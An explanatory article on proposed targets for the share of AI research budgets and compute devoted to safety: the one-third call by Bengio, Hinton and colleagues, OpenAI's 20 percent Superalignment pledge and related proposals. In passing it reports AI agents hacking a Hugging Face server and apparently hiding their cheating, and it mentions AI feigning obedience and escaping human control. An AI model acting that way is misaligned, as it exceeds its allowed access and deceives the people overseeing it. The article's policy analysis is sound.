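# Proposed targets for the share of AI research spending devoted to safety

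## What a target for the safety share measures

A safety share is the part of a stated total that goes to research on making artificial intelligence safer. The total may be money, computing power, staff or published papers. Since 2023, researchers, companies and policy groups have proposed targets for this share, mostly for frontier AI companies, the few firms that train the most capable models. OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called in the journal *Science* for at least one third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggested a legal minimum of 25 percent of a company's computing power.

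Nobody can rank these numbers as they stand, because one is a percentage of a budget and the other two are percentages of different amounts of computing power. A third of a company's research could amount to more or less safety work than a quarter of all its computing power, depending on how much of that power the company uses for research.

### Three uses of compute

Compute is the computing power that AI companies use to train, test and run models. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan divides a frontier company's compute among three uses. Capability research aims mainly to make models more capable, for example by training a stronger model or testing a better training method. Safety research aims mainly to make models less likely to cause harm. External inference means running finished models for paying customers and other outside users,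 for example to answer their questions or write code.

Safety research, capability research and serving customers all compete for the same chips. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, says in its stock-market registration statement that it moves a single pool of compute between research, model development, customers and internal use. Gan also quotes the company's remark that demand has historically exceeded capacity. A company with no idle chips therefore has to take compute from its customers or from capability research to raise its safety share.

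Real accounts would need more than three lines. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a hypothetical disclosure in which 19 percent of compute goes to serving customers, 64 percent to capability research, 4 percent to other research and 4 percent to "safeguard classifiers", while 7 percent sits idle. Safeguard classifiers are models that screen the use of other models. They make a product safer, but running them isn't research. If all the "other research" were safety research, a company that also counted its classifiers would report a safety share of 8 percent instead of 4 without changing anything it does.

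### One company, several percentages

Take an invented company with 100 units of compute. It puts 50 units into capability research, 5 into safety research and 45 into serving customers. (Gan assumes the same split in his model. It describes no actual company.)

The total of which a safety share is taken is its base. With all compute as the base, the invented company's safety share is 5 percent. Serving customers isn't research, though, and someone might reasonably leave those 45 units out. The base is then research compute, 55 units, and the safety share is 5 out of 55, or 9.1 percent. To convert between the two, multiply by the part of all compute that goes to research:

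safety share of all compute = safety share of research compute × (research compute ÷ all compute)

Here that is 9.1 percent × 0.55 = 5 percent.

The conversion factor differs between companies and can move a lot within a year. Gan cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that put research and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. A target of 20 percent of research compute would have meant about 15 percent of all compute on the earlier figure and 10 percent on the later one. (These are shares of dollars, which track chips only roughly.)

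Narrowing the base further changes the percentage again. For one week in July 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its compute for AI research and development, and about 12 percent of the portion used for AI-driven research, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). Either number could honestly be reported as the safety share. At a company that divided its compute like the invented one, the 6 percent would be 3.3 percent of all compute.

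Suppose the invented company wants safety to have one third of its research compute. If total research stays at 55 units, safety needs about 18 of them, 13 more than it has, and capability research drops from 50 units to about 37. The company could instead leave capability research at 50 and take the extra compute from serving customers. Total research then grows along with safety, so safety needs 25 units out of 75 to reach one third. The company could also meet the target without adding any safety work, by leaving safety at 5 units and cutting capability research to 10. That might still lower the risk, since capability research has slowed down, but it isn't what most people would picture on hearing that a company devotes a third of its research compute to safety.

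### Money, staff and papers

A target can measure staff or spending instead of compute. Suppose each unit of compute costs the invented company $10 million a year, and it employs 400 researchers at $500,000 each, 60 of them in safety. Safety then has 15 percent of the research staff and 9.1 percent of the research compute. The research budget is $750 million, with $550 million for compute and $200 million for salaries. Safety gets $80 million of that, or 10.7 percent. The company's safety share for the same year could therefore be 5, 9.1, 10.7 or 15 percent, depending on what the target measures.

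The salaries and headcounts here are invented, but there is reason to expect the staff share to exceed the compute share in practice, because safety research usually needs less compute than training very large frontier models. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that Anthropic attached this caveat to its own figures. Some safety research relies more on people's expertise than on chips. A low compute share is therefore weak evidence of neglect. A compute target also differs from a budget target with the same percentage, and is probably harder to fill with useful work.

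Papers are easy for an outsider to count, but they are the least direct measure of effort. *safety blogs*, an analysis of company publications, collected 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and used a language model to judge from each title whether the work was about safety. Such a count gives a short post the same weight as a year-long project. The version on the forum LessWrong, *how much of ai labs research is safety*, found a falling safety share at Anthropic, but noted that the company might have started saying more in public about its capabilities work without changing the share of its research devoted to safety.

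### The parts of a target

The number in a target means little unless the target also specifies what counts as safety research, what spending total the share is calculated from, whom the target binds, what period it covers, and who checks compliance.

The three best-known proposals differ on what counts. By Gan's account, the call in *Science* covers the broad area of safety and ethical use, while OpenAI's pledge was for the alignment of superintelligence, or getting AI that is far more capable than people to act as intended. The 25 percent in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* covers research whose code and results the company publishes, with limited exceptions, and compute it donates to outside safety nonprofits. Safety work that a company keeps secret would count towards Anthropic's 6 percent but not towards the AI Futures Project's 25 percent.

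Whatever definition a target adopts, some of the work it counts as safety research will also make models more capable, an effect called capability spillover. The AI Futures Project assumes in its modelling that 25 percent of compute in safety research would advance capability as much as another 5 percent spent directly on capability research. This figure is a guess, and nobody has measured the effect. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, define capability work instead, and would rather misclassify harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else.

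The safety share depends on which compute the base includes. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the compute that each large developer uses, which differs from the compute it owns. Some developers mostly rent from cloud companies, so a rule about owned chips would miss much of what they do. Idle chips also change the share. If 7 of 100 units stand idle, 5 units of safety research are 5 percent of the compute a company has and 5.4 percent of the compute it uses. On the website for their proposal (2026), Dean and Larsen address this by counting GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour) and asking each company for a database that accounts for all the compute it uses.

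The share also depends on the period measured. In one quarter of the year, during a large training run, the invented company might use 65 units of compute for capability research and 30 to serve customers. In the other three quarters it might use 45 and 50, which keeps its yearly averages at 50 and 45. Safety research gets 5 units throughout, but its share of research compute is 7.1 percent during the training run and 10 percent the rest of the year. Anthropic's published figure covers a single week, 13 to 20 July 2026, and readers can't tell from it whether a large training run was under way.

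A target can also take effect at a capability milestone instead of on a date. The AI Futures Project models its minimums as starting at the Automated Coder, its name for AI that fully automates software engineering. It would then have the government adjust the percentages as capabilities change, using a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Both ideas serve pacing, which means deliberately moderating how soon companies develop AI systems above a given capability level. OpenAI's pledge and the one-third call were meant to increase safety research. A minimum designed for pacing is also meant to keep compute away from capability research, so it may make sense to set it higher than safety researchers alone could put to good use.

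The last part of a target is how to check that it has been met. Anthropic's 6 percent is the company's own estimate, and Gan says it relies on best-effort labels. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors verify the reports. The AI Futures Project would give such auditors roughly the same access as a privileged employee. It also lists government agencies, representatives of rival companies and whistleblowers as possible checkers.

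### A fixed amount or a growing one

OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured *to date*, which fixed the amount on the day of the promise. A target could instead be a share of whatever compute a company has at any given time. With compute growing as fast as it has, the choice between the two soon matters more than the percentage.

Gan assumes, as an illustration and not an estimate, that compute doubles every six months. He notes that Anthropic's spending on compute grew about that fast, rising fourfold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, but calls that a fast case. At that rate, the hypothetical company has 100 units of compute today, 400 in a year and 1,600 in two years. Suppose it sets aside 20 percent of today's compute for safety, while a rival of the same size and growth rate promises 5 percent of whatever compute it has at the time.

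| | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All compute at each company | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Safety compute, 20 percent of today's stock | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| The same, as a share of all compute | 20% | 5% | 1.25% |
| Safety compute, 5 percent of the current stock | 5 | 20 | 80 |

The two companies have equal safety compute after one year. After two, the rival, whose promise sounds more modest, has four times as much. If growth were slower, the rival would take longer to overtake the other company, but it would eventually do so at any steady rate of growth.

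### Pledges and legal minimums

A company that makes a voluntary pledge usually decides for itself what counts toward the pledge and whether it has kept its word. If it moves chips from capability research to safety and its rivals don't, it may fall behind them.

A minimum safety share is a rule that a company must spend at least a stated part of its compute or budget on safety research. If a government imposes the rule, it applies to the company's rivals too, at least within one country, which removes much of the competitive disadvantage of complying. A company can interpret its own pledge in good faith, but a regulator needs definitions strict enough to bind companies that would rather not comply. Government involvement doesn't guarantee a minimum share. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but Gan points out that it sets aside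 no compute for safety research.

The main proposals, with the parts that each one specifies:

| Date | Proposer | Number | Base | Whom it binds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | OpenAI | 20 percent, over four years | Compute OpenAI had secured by then | OpenAI, by its own pledge |
| 2024 | Bengio, Hinton and colleagues | At least one third | AI research and development budgets | Nobody; it is a call |
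| August 2026 | AI Futures Project | 5 to 20 percent, as a pilot | A company's compute | Companies that join a trial with the US government |
| August 2026 | AI Futures Project | At least 25 percent, after a start at about 5 | A company's compute | US frontier AI companies, by law |
| November 2026 | Larsen and Dean | At most 15 percent for capability research | A company's compute | AI companies |

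Larsen and Dean's proposal caps capability research but sets no safety share. A company could use the freed compute to serve customers or do safety research, so it could comply without doing more safety research than before.

The 25 percent minimum comes with a rule that at least 70 percent of compute must serve outside customers. Under both rules, the invented company would have 5 units left for capability research, down from 50, and safety research would have 25 of the 30 research units, or 83 percent. Without the customer rule, the company could take all 20 extra safety units from its customers and leave capability research at 50, which would give safety one third of research compute.

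## The call for at least one third of research budgets

Two overlapping groups of scientists proposed the one-third figure about a week apart in late October 2023, shortly before the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. One group revised its paper for *Science* in May 2024, publishing it the day before a second summit opened in Seoul. Both groups wanted a third of research spending to go to safety, but they differed on who should pay and what should count toward the third. Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote both versions of the paper, has since asked for a third of computing power, rather than spending, to go to safety.

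### How the wording differs

In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked large technology companies and public funding bodies to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on "ensuring safety and ethical use". They described this as comparable to what these organisations spend on AI capabilities. Three of the 24 authors (Bengio, Hinton and Andrew Yao) had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The others included the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

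The other group had met earlier that month at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. Their joint statement appears in English and Chinese in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They asked leading AI developers to promise that at least a third of their AI R&D spending would go "on AI safety". They also wanted government agencies to support university and non-profit work on safety and governance with no smaller a share. The Chinese wording is a little more exact, with a third of R&D *funds* going to safety *research*. The English phrase "on AI safety" could also cover running safeguards on finished products.

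Nineteen people signed the statement, including HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Six had also co-written the 2023 paper: Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell, Ya-Qin Zhang, Gillian Hadfield and Dawn Song. Hinton didn't sign, and the organisers' page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists him only under the group's later statements from Beijing and Venice.

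The *Science* version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, has one more author, Trevor Darrell, and asks the same organizations for the same share of the same budgets. It adds that the money should go towards research problems listed in the article, as well as to safety and ethical use in general. It also suggests ways for governments to pay besides ordinary grants, such as prizes and advance market commitments (promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet).

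The publicity was less precise. AAAS, the publisher of *Science*, wrote in a press release that companies and funders should invest "at least one-third of their budgets", according to Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*. That is a much larger sum than a third of their research budgets. The invented company from the previous section spends $750 million on research, including $80 million on safety, and $1.2 billion in all when the chips that serve its customers are included. A third of its research budget is $250 million, while a third of its total spending is $400 million, more than half of what it spends on research.

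Both groups ask companies to promise the share, and neither proposes to make it law. The *Science* article calls on governments to mandate risk assessments, give outside auditors access to models and make developers show that their systems are safe, but it doesn't include the spending share among these requirements. The Ditchley signatories wanted mandatory registration of powerful models and independent audits, but asked only for a "commitment" on spending. In the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), Russell described the *Science* article as a call for strict regulation rather than voluntary codes, which is true of most of the article but not of the one-third share. Neither group set a deadline or named anyone to check compliance.

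### What "safety and ethical use" covers

The 2023 paper lists five kinds of research problem:

- overseeing AI systems that can produce false but convincing output;
- making systems behave predictably in new situations (robustness);
- understanding how models work inside (interpretability);
- detecting hazardous abilities earlier;
- preparing for failures seen so far only in theory, such as an AI that feigns obedience.

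The *Science* version lists nine research areas. It splits the testing of models into tests for dangerous capabilities and tests for alignment. It adds "inclusive AI development", which means reducing bias and reflecting the values of the many populations that AI will affect. It also adds both the assessment of risks to society and "resilience", meaning tools to detect and defend against AI-enabled threats such as influence operations, biological attacks and cyberattacks.

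The list nearly doubled but the fraction stayed at one third, so a company could meet the 2024 version with less work on the original five problems. Neither version defines "ethical use", which could widen the list further. The Ditchley statement is narrower. Just before asking for the spending, its signatories describe the research they have in mind: aligning systems with their designers' intent and with appropriate norms and values, making them robust against attackers and rare failures, and keeping humans in sufficient control. They mention governance research only in their request to governments.

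### Hinton's version: a third of compute

In June 2024, a month after the *Science* article, Hinton said in an interview that companies should use 20 to 30 percent of their computing resources to study how an AI smarter than people might escape human control (BNN Bloomberg, *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says*, 2024). In April 2025 he told CBS that the share should be "like a third" of computing power (CBS News, *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*).

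Hinton didn't say whether he meant a third of all a company's compute or only of its research compute. If he meant all compute, the hypothetical company would have to increase safety's share from 5 of its 100 units to about 33. If it still used 45 units to serve customers, capability research would fall from 50 units to 22. If he meant only research compute, safety would need about 18 units.

| Version | Share | Base | Safety spending at the invented company |
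| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current spending | 10.7% | Research budget | $80 million |
| 2023 paper and *Science* article | At least one third | AI R&D budget | At least $250 million |
| Ditchley statement | One third as a minimum | Developers' AI R&D | At least $250 million |
| AAAS press release | At least one third | "Budgets" | At least $400 million |
| Hinton, June 2024 | 20 to 30% | Computing resources | $200 to 300 million for compute alone |
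| Hinton, April 2025 | About one third | Computing power | About $333 million for compute alone |

(The last two rows take all compute as the base.)

Hinton had reason to think in terms of compute. He told BNN Bloomberg that it would be wise to do "lots of empirical experiments" on AI while it is still slightly less smart than people, and experiments on models near the frontier need many chips. Much of the research on the *Science* list, such as assessing how a model's abilities might cause harm in society, needs far fewer.

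CBS asked the AI labs in its report how much of their compute they use for safety research, and none of them gave a number. All said that safety was important and that they supported regulation in general, though CBS added that they had mostly opposed the rules lawmakers had proposed so far. A company may have commercial reasons to keep its use of chips secret, so the refusal isn't evidence that any particular lab's share was small. Without the numbers, though, nobody outside the labs could tell how far they were from a third. More than a year later, Anthropic estimated that safety took 6 percent of its AI R&D compute during one week in July 2026.

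### The argument for a large share

None of the texts sets out its reasoning as a formal argument, but the *Science* article comes close. It can be put in four steps:

1. Advanced AI may cause extreme harm, possibly within a decade or two.
2. Preventing that harm takes research that won't happen as a by-product of making models more capable.
3. Only a small part of current effort goes to this research.
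4. Companies and public funders should therefore spend about as much on it as they spend on capabilities, and at least a third of their research budgets.

Bengio and colleagues argue that AI is dangerous mostly by describing how things could go wrong. In their account, companies train systems on goals that only roughly match what people want, the systems learn to act on their own, and they then gain money, influence or access to computers to achieve their goals. The paper cites research for many of these steps, but its abstract acknowledges that researchers lack consensus on exactly how such risks arise. Hinton puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction within a few decades at 10 to 20 percent. According to The Financial Express' *'Same as pharma'*, he has called this a personal estimate and not the result of detailed statistical analysis.

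In 2026, after the *Science* article was published, AI agents working on a task for OpenAI hacked into a server of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and appeared to work on hiding that they had cheated, the *Financial Express* reports. The article had warned that systems might pursue unintended goals by exploiting security vulnerabilities. The incident makes that warning much harder to dismiss as speculation. It is only weak evidence about extinction, because people discovered the attack and it didn't lead to a catastrophe.

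The paper also argues that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. If that's right, it is better to spend too much on safety than too little. This is a good reason to choose a high number when in doubt, but it doesn't determine how high, since the same reasoning would support a half or nine tenths.

The claim that safety needs its own research has more direct support. The authors say that making models bigger won't solve these problems by itself, and cite experiments in which some aspects of robustness improved with scale while others stayed the same or got worse. They write that some problems may need "leaps of progress", and they don't know whether technical work can solve them in time. They argue that more research may help because few people have tried. If safety stays too difficult, they expect that extreme governance measures will be needed to stop companies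 from cutting corners.

The texts' evidence is weakest on how little effort now goes to safety. In 2023 the authors wrote only that humanity puts "far less" into safety than into capabilities. For *Science* they added an estimate, based on two counts of the research literature, that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. That is good evidence of neglect in published research, but the target is a share of R&D budgets, and the companies with the largest budgets don't publish all their work. In April 2026 Hinton suggested that "maybe one percent" of work on AI goes to making it safer, according to Malay Mail's *'Like a car with no steering wheel'* (2026), but he didn't say what he was counting. Both estimates are far below a third, which matters more for the argument than which one is right.

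None of the texts explains how "too little" becomes "at least a third". In the *Science* version, the number follows the words "Given the stakes" and has a citation to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. In the 2023 version, the same citation was attached to the claim in the next sentence that the field must make these problems central. It was therefore probably meant to support the importance of the problems, not the size of the share.

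The nearest thing to a justification is the phrase "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", which matches the one-third figure only loosely. If a company's research consists only of safety and capabilities, a third for safety leaves twice as much for capabilities. The two amounts are equal only if another third goes to something else. awestover's notes on the article, *science AI xrisk article*, restate the proposal as "at least half" of the budget. This is what "comparable" would mean if the authors had meant equal funding in a two-way split, but it isn't what they wrote. They most likely wanted safety and capabilities research to be of the same order of magnitude, and picked a simple fraction that fits.

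Deriving a specific number from these premises would also require knowing how much each extra dollar of safety research reduces the risk, and what people lose when capabilities arrive later. Economists have since built models that include these factors, such as Gan's, but the scientists who made the call didn't use such a model.

### Objections

The target has no derivation, so it can be criticized as arbitrary, though this matters less for a company far below it. The invented company spends $80 million on safety. It would have to spend $150 million under a target of 20 percent of its research budget, $250 million under a target of a third, and $375 million under a target of half. Someone who accepts the argument should want the company to spend more under any of these targets, and the company can start increasing its spending before the best target is settled. Hinton doesn't seem to treat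 the number as exact, since he went from "at least one-third" of budgets to 20 to 30 percent of compute and then to "like a third" within a year. The criticism is stronger against a legal minimum, because a legislator has to pick one number, and for this company the difference between 20 percent and a third is $100 million a year.

The shortage of skilled people is a more serious problem, at least in the short run. If the invented company wanted to spend $250 million on safety with the same mix of salaries and compute as now, it would need about 188 safety researchers, up from 60. It could move 128 of its 340 other researchers to safety, and some would be good at it, since much of the work uses the same skills. Or it could keep its 60 safety researchers and give each more than four times as much compute, but many wouldn't have useful experiments to run on it. Pay would also rise if every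 company tried to hire at once. Doubling the salaries of the 60 safety researchers would add $30 million to the safety budget without adding any research.

Funding for doctoral students, academic labs and prizes can increase the supply of researchers over several years. This is a reason to include public funders, as both groups did, and to phase the share in, which neither group proposed.

A company could also reach a third by relabelling existing work as safety research. The invented company needs another $170 million of safety spending, about a quarter of its capability budget. It may already pay for work that makes its models more reliable in unfamiliar situations, reduces bias or helps customers defend against cyberattacks. It could call this work robustness, inclusive development and resilience, which are all on the *Science* list.

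The breadth of the category may be deliberate. The paper argues that present and future harms often share mechanisms and solutions, so work on one helps with the other. It also offers a partial test of what belongs on the list, which is meant to cover problems that won't go away as models get bigger. By that test, reliability work that a larger model would make unnecessary shouldn't count. But nobody is responsible for applying the test, and a company that wants to relabel its work will usually find a reason why it passes.

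The target's breadth also complicates comparisons with current spending, a problem that gets less attention. If bias and cyberdefence count towards the target, they should also count towards current spending. A company might, for example, already spend 15 percent of its research budget on the broad category and 3 percent on research to keep AI under control. Comparing a narrow estimate of current effort with a broad target makes the required increase look larger than it is.

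Hinton himself worried about competition. He told BNN Bloomberg that if one large company pulled out of the race, the others would keep going, and he had little faith that companies would individually choose safety over profits. In his *Banquet speech* (2024) at the Nobel ceremony, he said there was now evidence that companies motivated by short-term profits won't make safety their top priority. If he's right, a call for voluntary spending is unlikely to persuade the companies that matter most.

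Hinton's answer was to make every company do it. He wasn't sure that companies would object to setting aside about a third of their compute if all of them had to, since it would be "equally difficult for all of them". Whether it would be depends on whether the third comes from all compute or only from research compute. With a third of all compute, the invented company would have 22 units left for capability research if it didn't take any from its customers. A rival of the same size that uses 75 units for research and 25 for customers would have 42 left, so the company that serves more customers would fall behind. A third of research compute would leave both with two thirds of what they use for research, which is closer to what Hinton described. Governments could also fund safety research directly, without requiring any company to give up chips. Hinton has proposed that they do this and provide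 resources to independent researchers, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)*.

Spending may also be the wrong thing to regulate, because a company can spend a third of its budget on safety and still release a dangerous model. Many of the same scientists want developers to show that their systems are safe before deploying them. In the autumn of 2026 Hinton compared this to the approval of new drugs, which he said takes about a billion dollars' worth of work per drug. Under such a rule, the safety share would depend on how much it cost to convince the regulator. If proving a model safe cost $1 billion, the share would be 25 percent for a model that cost $3 billion to develop and 9 percent for one that cost $10 billion.

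I think the best argument for the one-third call is that nobody yet knows how to prove that a very capable AI is safe. According to "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science*, current tests can sometimes demonstrate dangerous abilities but can't reliably rule them out. Someone has to fund the research needed for better tests, and a developer has little reason to start it before a regulator demands the results.

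### Who has adopted it

No company, public funder or legislature appears to have adopted the one-third figure. OpenAI made its 20 percent pledge three months before the 2023 paper and used a different base. Anthropic's 6 percent of AI R&D compute would have to rise more than fivefold to reach a third. Safety may take a larger share of its budget than of its compute, but the difference would have to be very large to close the gap.

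Lawmakers have been more willing to require disclosure than spending. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, from September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The *Science* paper had called for both incident reporting and whistleblower protection. New York's RAISE Act also centres on published safety plans and incident reports. Neither law sets a minimum share of research spending for safety. Gan points out that the White House accord of September 2026 doesn't set aside compute for safety research either.

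Companies objected to regulation well before any of these laws. In *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say*, Mukherjee reported for Reuters in 2023 that they had warned of high compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks. Russell called such complaints "ridiculous" and said that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies do. Neither side was specifically discussing the share of spending, so this exchange is poor evidence of how companies would respond to a binding share.

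Public funders haven't clearly done better, although some of the scientists who made the call have influence over public money. Bengio's institute, Mila, and the Vector Institute in Toronto, where several other authors work, help carry out Canada's national AI strategy, as BetaKit's *Hinton, Bengio, among 24 expert signatories with policy-focused AI recommendations* noted at the time. The strategy's second phase had a budget of 443 million Canadian dollars and focused on commercialisation and standards. The government set that budget in 2022, before the call, so it doesn't show that anyone rejected the idea.

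When the *Science* article appeared, the US AI Safety Institute had an annual budget of $10 million, compared with $6.7 billion for the Food and Drug Administration, according to the University of Oxford. The think tank IFP has since proposed at least $84 million a year for the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This is a fixed sum for one agency, so it wouldn't grow with government or company spending on AI.

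## OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute

On 5 July 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Within a year OpenAI had disbanded the team at the centre of the plan, and people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI told US senators that it was keeping its promise. Both claims could be true, because the pledge's wording is unclear about how much compute OpenAI had to provide, when, and for what work.

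### The Superalignment team

OpenAI wrote in the announcement that it had no way to steer or control a superintelligent AI. The usual method for steering models at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes a model more likely to give answers like the ones people rate highly. The method depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones, so OpenAI expected it to fail once models did work that people couldn't follow.

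OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to find a replacement for existing alignment methods within four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human researcher, then run it at large scale to work out how to align more capable systems. To trust such a system, they first needed a way to train it on tasks that people struggle to judge, mainly by having other AI systems help evaluate the results. They would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for problems inside the model. Finally, they would deliberately train some misaligned models to check whether their tests caught them.

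Leike gave a rough timetable in *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), an interview for the podcast AXRP. By mid-2025, he wanted to know which techniques would work. By mid-2026, he wanted to have mostly finished the automated researcher, which left a year for it to help with superintelligence itself.

This plan depended more on compute than on staff. The team had about 20 people, and Leike doubted it would grow past 100 in the four years. He described the strategy as turning compute into alignment, because once an automated researcher works, a company can get more research by running more copies of it.

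### Why 20 percent

OpenAI gave no reason for the number in its announcement. Filan asked Leike why it was 20 percent and not 5 or 80. Leike answered that it had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but that with a much larger number, people would have doubted that OpenAI could deliver it and still train frontier models. He didn't claim that anyone had worked out how much compute the problem needed. He said the team might need much less, or might need to ask for a lot more.

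The number was partly a signal. In an interview with Rob Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leike said people should compare the pledge with other spending on alignment, not with spending on capabilities. He thought it plausible that OpenAI had promised more than all other investments in alignment combined. Three months later, "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", the paper that made the one-third call, compared safety with capabilities instead. A pledge that is large for the alignment field can still look modest next to the company's own capability research.

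One of Wiblin's listeners asked whether OpenAI might be raising its investment in capabilities much more than its investment in alignment. Leike replied that the pledge was a lot more than three times what OpenAI had spent on alignment before, but he gave no figure for capabilities.

### How much compute OpenAI promised

Leike told Filan that "secured to date" covered all the compute OpenAI had access to in July 2023 plus what it had on order. When Filan asked whether OpenAI would keep the same proportion as new chips arrived, Leike said it depended on how things went.

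Many readers understood the promise differently, partly because of its word order. "Over the next four years" describes when OpenAI will dedicate the compute, but it comes right after "secured to date". The South China Morning Post reported a pledge of 20 percent of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which readers could easily take to include chips bought up to 2027. The Decoder wrote of 20 percent of "today's secured computing power", which matches Leike's explanation.

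Even with the right base, the amount is unclear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an investigation for *Fortune*, quotes a source familiar with the team's work who said there were never clear metrics for calculating the 20 percent. Nobody told the team whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years with most of the compute in the fourth.

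The first two readings differ by a factor of four because "compute" can mean a set of chips or the work those chips do. Suppose the stock of chips in July 2023 was 100 units, and a unit-year is the work one unit does in a year. If OpenAI promised a fifth of the chips, it must give alignment research the use of 20 units for four years, or 80 unit-years. If it promised a fifth of the work those chips do in one year, it must give 20 unit-years in total, or 5 a year over the four years.

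The table shows what each reading of the pledge requires if OpenAI's compute grows tenfold by the fourth year, which is an assumption to make the arithmetic easy, not an estimate. The last row shows the promise that many people thought OpenAI had made.

| Unit-years of compute | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of OpenAI's compute | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
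| 20 percent of the July 2023 stock each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 percent of that stock each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 percent of that stock for three years, then the rest | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |
| 20 percent of all compute each year | 20 | 40 | 100 | 200 | 360 |

A fixed 20 units a year is 20 percent of the company's compute in the first year and 2 percent in the fourth. At 5 units a year, the share falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. Someone who expected a fifth of all compute throughout would expect 18 times as much as the pledge requires on its narrowest reading.

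OpenAI could have made the promise sincerely and still given the team only a small share of the compute in the first year, as long as the team got more when it had a use for more. Leike told Wiblin that none of the team's methods were ready to run at scale yet, and on his timetable the automated researcher wouldn't be mostly finished until the third year. Starting at the full amount would also have been difficult in practice. If, for example, 60 of the 100 units were running in July 2023 and 40 were still on order, handing over 20 at once would have taken a third of the chips in use.

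### What the team received

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in mid-May 2024. A few days later Kahn, citing half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work, reported that OpenAI had never given the team the promised compute.

The sources said that OpenAI reassesses its compute budget every quarter and that the team was allocated far less than 20 percent. Between quarters, researchers can ask for extra capacity, known inside the company as "flex" compute, but the sources said that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. According to them, Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

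By this account, OpenAI never reserved any chips for the pledge. The team had to compete for compute each quarter with everyone else, and its success depended on who argued for it. Five of the sources said the team's shortage of compute got worse after November 2023, when the board fired chief executive Sam Altman and then reinstated him under pressure from the staff. Sutskever had voted for the firing and did no work at OpenAI after Altman returned. The sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to win it compute. One source said the shortage had been there from the start, which would make it harder to blame on the events of that November.

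Leike's statement is the best evidence from a named person. After resigning, he wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and had sometimes struggled for compute. He gave no percentage and didn't mention the pledge in the passages Kahn quotes, but he had co-led the team and publicly promised that the compute would be available.

Kahn's sources wanted anonymity because they feared for their jobs or their equity in the company. People close to a research team may also overstate how badly it needed chips. Still, all of the sources agreed that the team never got anything near 20 percent of the compute secured by July 2023, and Leike's statement fits their account. This is strong evidence about the team's own budget, but much weaker evidence about the rest of OpenAI, where other people might have been using compute for the same problem.

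The only reported figure for the team's share of OpenAI's compute came two years later, from a *New Yorker* investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported that the investigation was published on 6 April 2026 and drew on memos by Sutskever and others. According to Tech Brew's summary of the investigation, the team got only around 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

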